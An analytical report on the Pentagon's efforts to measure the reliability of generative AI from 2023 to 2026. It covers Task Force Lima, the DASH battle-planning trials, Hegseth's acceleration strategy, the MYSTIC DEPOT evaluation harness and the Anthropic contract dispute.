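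Scale AI's plan came closest to producing the error rates that Martell needed. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) describes the company's one-year contract with his office. Scale AI would work with Defense Department insiders to write prompts and good responses, which reviewers would check in several rounds. It would keep these examples back as a test set, because a model that has learned from the questions can score well from memory. The results would go into model cards, short documents describing where a model performs well and how to measure its performance. Eventually, models would also alert officials when they strayed from the subjects they had been tested on.

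The announcement set out a plan to measure the models but contained no measured rates. Showing 99% accuracy for each of Task Force Lima's 184 use cases would take about 55,000 examples in total, even if the models made no mistakes.

Scale AI had a commercial interest in the models it would be testing. Its statement named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among its customers and said its data powered the most advanced models. It also had other business with the Pentagon. The Mack Institute at Wharton lists a $250 million purchase agreement from 2022 and a later role in Thunderforge, a project to bring generative AI into military planning. These ties are a good reason for the department to keep control of the test questions and the marking, though they don't show that Scale AI's tests would be biased.

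### Battle plans in ten seconds

The Air Force has published results from trials of AI on a military task, although the tools were not necessarily LLMs. In a 2025 experiment called DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build software that chose weapons for given targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that an algorithm produced a course of action (a plan for achieving the objective) in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives slightly different figures, with AI producing ten plans in about eight seconds and humans producing three in 16 minutes.

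Not all the plans were viable. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trial, said that some called for using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer has to know the weapon and the forecast to notice the mistake, and the time spent checking reduces the time saved.

In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. Solutions to the same problem are likely to share mistakes, so the evidence of reliability is closer to 20 trials than to 6,000. Even a perfect result on 20 independent problems would show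 only that the error rate was below about 15%.

In the next trial, DASH 3, the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, against 48% for people, and the organisers saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers had deliberately taken the human planners outside their normal training, and that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data for it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* explains that weather was largely missing from the simulation, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The trial is therefore poor evidence on whether the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons under cloud.

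A tool that gets 97% where people get 48% would probably count as mature on Parsons' scale, and therefore as suitable for unsupervised operations. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

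## How analysts and the Pentagon responded as adoption went ahead

Martell's office intended the maturity model to help officials judge which tools were ready for which jobs. Streilein promised version 1.0 by the end of June 2024, about ten weeks after Martell left. Inside Defense quoted Captain Lugo as saying the office was working to release an initial version for comment "within the next month". There is no public record of a release. CDAO's *Resources*, the office's list of publications, includes the findings of Task Force Lima and a later toolkit, but not the maturity model.

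### What Task Force Lima concluded

The task force closed in December 2024, after 16 months. By spring 2024 it had looked at more than 200 proposed uses, and Streilein thought the most promising were in the back office, where staff fill out forms and summarise documents, Breaking Defense reported. He also saw a good use in intelligence analysis, because analysts are used to unreliable information and routinely double-check it. Both choices fit Martell's way of sorting uses, since a mistake on a form usually does little harm and analysts already have procedures for catching errors.

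The final findings, in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, are close to what Martell had been saying since 2023. Hallucinations, security weaknesses, limited testing techniques and the difficulty of finding out why a model gave a particular answer all restrict where the department can use generative AI. The summary says the technology "will never be perfect", so leaders should deploy it only where it is well suited, and users should understand its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security. It does not list suitable uses or give an error rate for any of them.

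The task force's first recommendation was to keep running pilots, and quickly. Units that tried the tools were finding problems and opportunities that nobody had anticipated, and a department that waits for mature models also delays learning where they fail. This is a good argument for pilots in low-risk jobs. Pilots also help with one difficulty in testing, because they produce the real questions that an outside tester has to guess at. If a unit logs those questions and has experts mark a random 300 of the answers, it will have a fair estimate of the error rate for its own work. It will learn much less from logging only the number of users, since users often fail to notice a hallucination. The task force recommended placing test teams inside the pilots, who could mark the answers, but it did not say how many they should mark or how many mistakes were too many.

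On 11 December 2024 the CDAO launched a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for generative AI. Project leaders work through it stage by stage as they design, build and deploy a system. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new version adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI and a prescreening guide for deciding whether generative AI is the right technology for the need. The guide is the part closest to Martell's demand, because it makes project leaders start with the job the system has to do. The announcement mentions no accuracy threshold and describes the toolkit as a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which each part of the department governs its own projects.

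A new group, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over the pilots. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the group's purpose is to speed up and expand the deployment of AI tools, including the most advanced models, in the areas that Task Force Lima had identified.

### Fewer testers and more users

The task force had wanted the CDAO to keep up with new ways of testing generative AI, with support from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office is independent of the armed services and checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant.

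By July the CDAO had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcement covered developing AI agents for national security work and set no error rate. That year the department also moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, under the research and engineering office. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the CDAO, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change helped the office work faster.

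Use of the models grew quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, had 80,000 users within three months of its launch in June 2024 and 700,000 by the time it closed in December 2025. GenAI.mil, a portal for the whole department, replaced it. The portal offered Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 officials announced the addition of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An analyst named Withers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems were "not yet fully reliable" and that there was "a risk of overconfidence in them".

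At this scale even a good model makes many mistakes. If 700,000 people each asked one question a day and 1% of the answers were wrong, the department would receive 7,000 wrong answers daily. A model that met five nines would still give seven. Most of the 7,000 would probably do no harm, but nobody can say which ones matter when a portal offers one chatbot for every purpose without defining its job. Lugo saw the same defect in many of the early proposals.

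Oversight staffing did not keep up with adoption. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Those figures come from an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO cites the department's own count of 378 AI use cases and recommends that the CDAO fix its shortage of responsible-AI staff.

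The GAO also surveyed people in charge of AI projects in ten parts of the department, asking about one project in each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Martell had asked vendors for monitoring tools nearly three years earlier, in May 2023. The ten projects include target recognition as well as AI agents, so the answers are not specific to LLMs, and ten hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378.

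### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, by the count in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Under the strategy, the Defense Department, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, is to become an "AI-first" force and give three million people access to leading models (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that he would rather have a model that sometimes behaves in unintended ways than get a better one too late.

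He does not set an error rate for any use case in the strategy, and several of his orders make it harder for anyone else to enforce one. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" to, among other things, data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles, though a more generous reading is that he wanted to remove obstacles to testing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. If a command wrote an acceptability condition of the kind Martell wanted, the board could normally waive it, because such conditions are not usually in statute.

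Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. This addresses one of Martell's complaints, that models are stale by the time a customer gets them, and newer models are usually better. But it leaves little time to gather evidence of reliability, because each new model needs a new test. If checking a ten-page summary takes half an hour, one person working full-time would need about a month to support a claim of 99% accuracy. An office could manage that for its most important jobs, but supporting a claim of 99.9% in the same month would take nine or ten people.

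The CDAO's instructions were to measure speed of deployment, usage and "mission impact", and future funding depends mainly on the last two. Mission impact could include errors if the CDAO defined it that way. Usage is a poor guide to reliability because, like Johnson's formula for time saved, it gives good scores to people who accept every answer without reading it.

The strategy sounds most like Martell where it orders benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion in buying models. Hegseth was concerned about ideological "tuning" that might stop a model giving "objectively truthful responses". A truthfulness benchmark would help Martell's soldier if it included questions about the soldier's equipment, since a model free of political slant can still make up the assembly steps. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a further objection, that military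 AI does need factual accuracy but objectivity is much harder to define and measure than Hegseth's order implies. Unlike an equipment list, an assessment of what an adversary intends often has no right answer that anyone can look up, and the people marking it may disagree for good reasons.

### Analysts on thresholds, and a new plan for testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a way to fill the gap left by the missing maturity model. It argues that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and recommends that the CDAO move beyond vendor-led pilots, set safety thresholds when it buys a model, retest the model throughout its life and keep the benchmarks in a shared repository. Testers would also attack the model before deployment to find its weaknesses, as Martell had invited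 hackers to do. An enforceable threshold at purchase is stronger than anything in Streilein's plan, since he did not want the maturity model to bar anyone from using a tool. But the threshold would have to vary by task to avoid repeating the mistake of judging a chatbot as a whole.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, is more worried about who chooses the threshold. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West compare AI with nuclear systems, for which societies agreed on tolerable levels of risk that engineers still use to evaluate defence equipment. Nobody has agreed on such levels for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have set looser standards of their own, using talk of an arms race to justify them, and that the military is sacrificing safety to adopt AI faster. They want democratic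 deliberation on how much harm to human life is acceptable.

Martell also wanted the requirement to come before the product. But he expected the department to write it, and his office invited vendors to help design the scale. One vendor's draft would have let a model work unsupervised once it matched the best people and met a benchmark, whatever it was. This is roughly the danger Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Public deliberation could hardly settle an acceptable error rate for each of 378 uses, so their argument applies best to the few in which a mistake could kill someone.

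In March 2026 the Pentagon took a step towards testing models itself. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", shared software for running the same tests on any vendor's model, under a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. The plan described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) covers much of what Martell lacked. Companies would work out with the government what a job requires, break it into tasks, write test inputs and scoring rules, establish a baseline, and make the tests hard to game. The harness would simulate poor network connections, run automated attacks and test new models continuously as they come out.

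The designers also want to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the evaluation must show whether teams do better than either would separately. A team could do worse than the model alone. Suppose clerks make mistakes in 5% of supply requests and a model in 2%. If the clerks catch half of the model's errors but also change 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones, about 4% of the requests will be wrong, twice the model's own error rate. Testing only the model would miss this, as would assuming that a reviewer only removes errors.

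MYSTIC DEPOT is a request for proposals, and the government would still have to set the passing scores. But it is the closest official successor to the datasets Streilein planned. It may also suit Hegseth's schedule, because only largely automated tests could keep up with a new model every few months.

### Anthropic's warning about its own product

In 2023 Martell complained that vendors would not tell the Pentagon what their models were bad at. Anthropic later did so during a contract dispute. Reuters' *How the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute over AI safeguards escalated* dates the dispute to January 2026, when the company refused to loosen the safeguards on its systems. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but Hegseth's strategy required contracts that permit "any lawful use".

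Only the first of Anthropic's two limits is about reliability. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence but said that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that the company had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but that the department had not accepted. Earlier the same day, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had written that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

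The two statements are similar on the weapons themselves, and the disagreement was over who decides. Martell's scheme supports both sides. He wanted the department to write the acceptability conditions, which would give vendors no veto over a use. He also wanted vendors to be frank about what their products could not do. Amodei's statement does this unusually plainly, although it gives no error rate and names no test that would change his mind. The phrase "any lawful use" does not resolve the matter. It stops a vendor from forbidding a use, but a model can still be too unreliable for a lawful use, so someone in the department has to make that judgement.

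The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the majority's argument was about control over the model, it did not settle whether Amodei was right about the model's reliability.

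### Martell at Lockheed Martin

Martell has worked for vendors since he left government. He was chief AI officer at Cohesity, a data company, before Lockheed Martin (2025) announced his appointment as its chief technology officer on 16 June 2025. Lockheed, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, buys AI from other companies and sells systems that contain it.

Martell spoke at an aerospace conference in Orlando, Florida, in January 2026, the same week the Pentagon announced Hegseth's strategy. He made much the same complaint about industry as before, saying it had "kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to the customer, Censer reported. He asked the audience to imagine delivering an F-35 fighter and leaving the buyer to find out whether it worked. "We wouldn't do that," he said. He said companies should "double down" on checking their own products, because whatever they deliver to a defence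 customer "is up to you to get correct".

Martell's comparison slightly flatters his employer, Lockheed, which makes the F-35. The government does not take Lockheed's word that the aircraft works; the operational test office that Hegseth cut oversaw separate trials of it. Martell did not take the analogy this far, but it implies that an AI model needs testing by its maker and then by somebody with no interest in the sale.

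He still backed the new strategy. "The Department is right in pushing hard for AI," he said, according to Aerospace America, and he told the audience that the value of Hegseth's push was to make industry help work out "when and where it's useful". This is broadly consistent with his position in 2023, when he said that he was delighted with the models as a scientist and approved of several uses for them. But he also said in Orlando that the government's slower adoption helps it when it has to validate a model. Hegseth's 30-day deadline removes much of that advantage.

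Martell told the same audience that "the onus of the output is still our responsibility". Whom he meant by "our" is unclear. If he meant the people who use the models, he was repeating Task Force Lima's rule that a human is always accountable. His remark about getting the product correct, however, puts the burden on the company that sells it. Users and sellers can share the responsibility if the company states how often its system is wrong on the job in question and the user decides whether that is good enough. Martell asked companies to build validation into their AI systems and to decide beforehand what they wanted to achieve and how they would measure it, but he gave no error rate for any of Lockheed's own systems.
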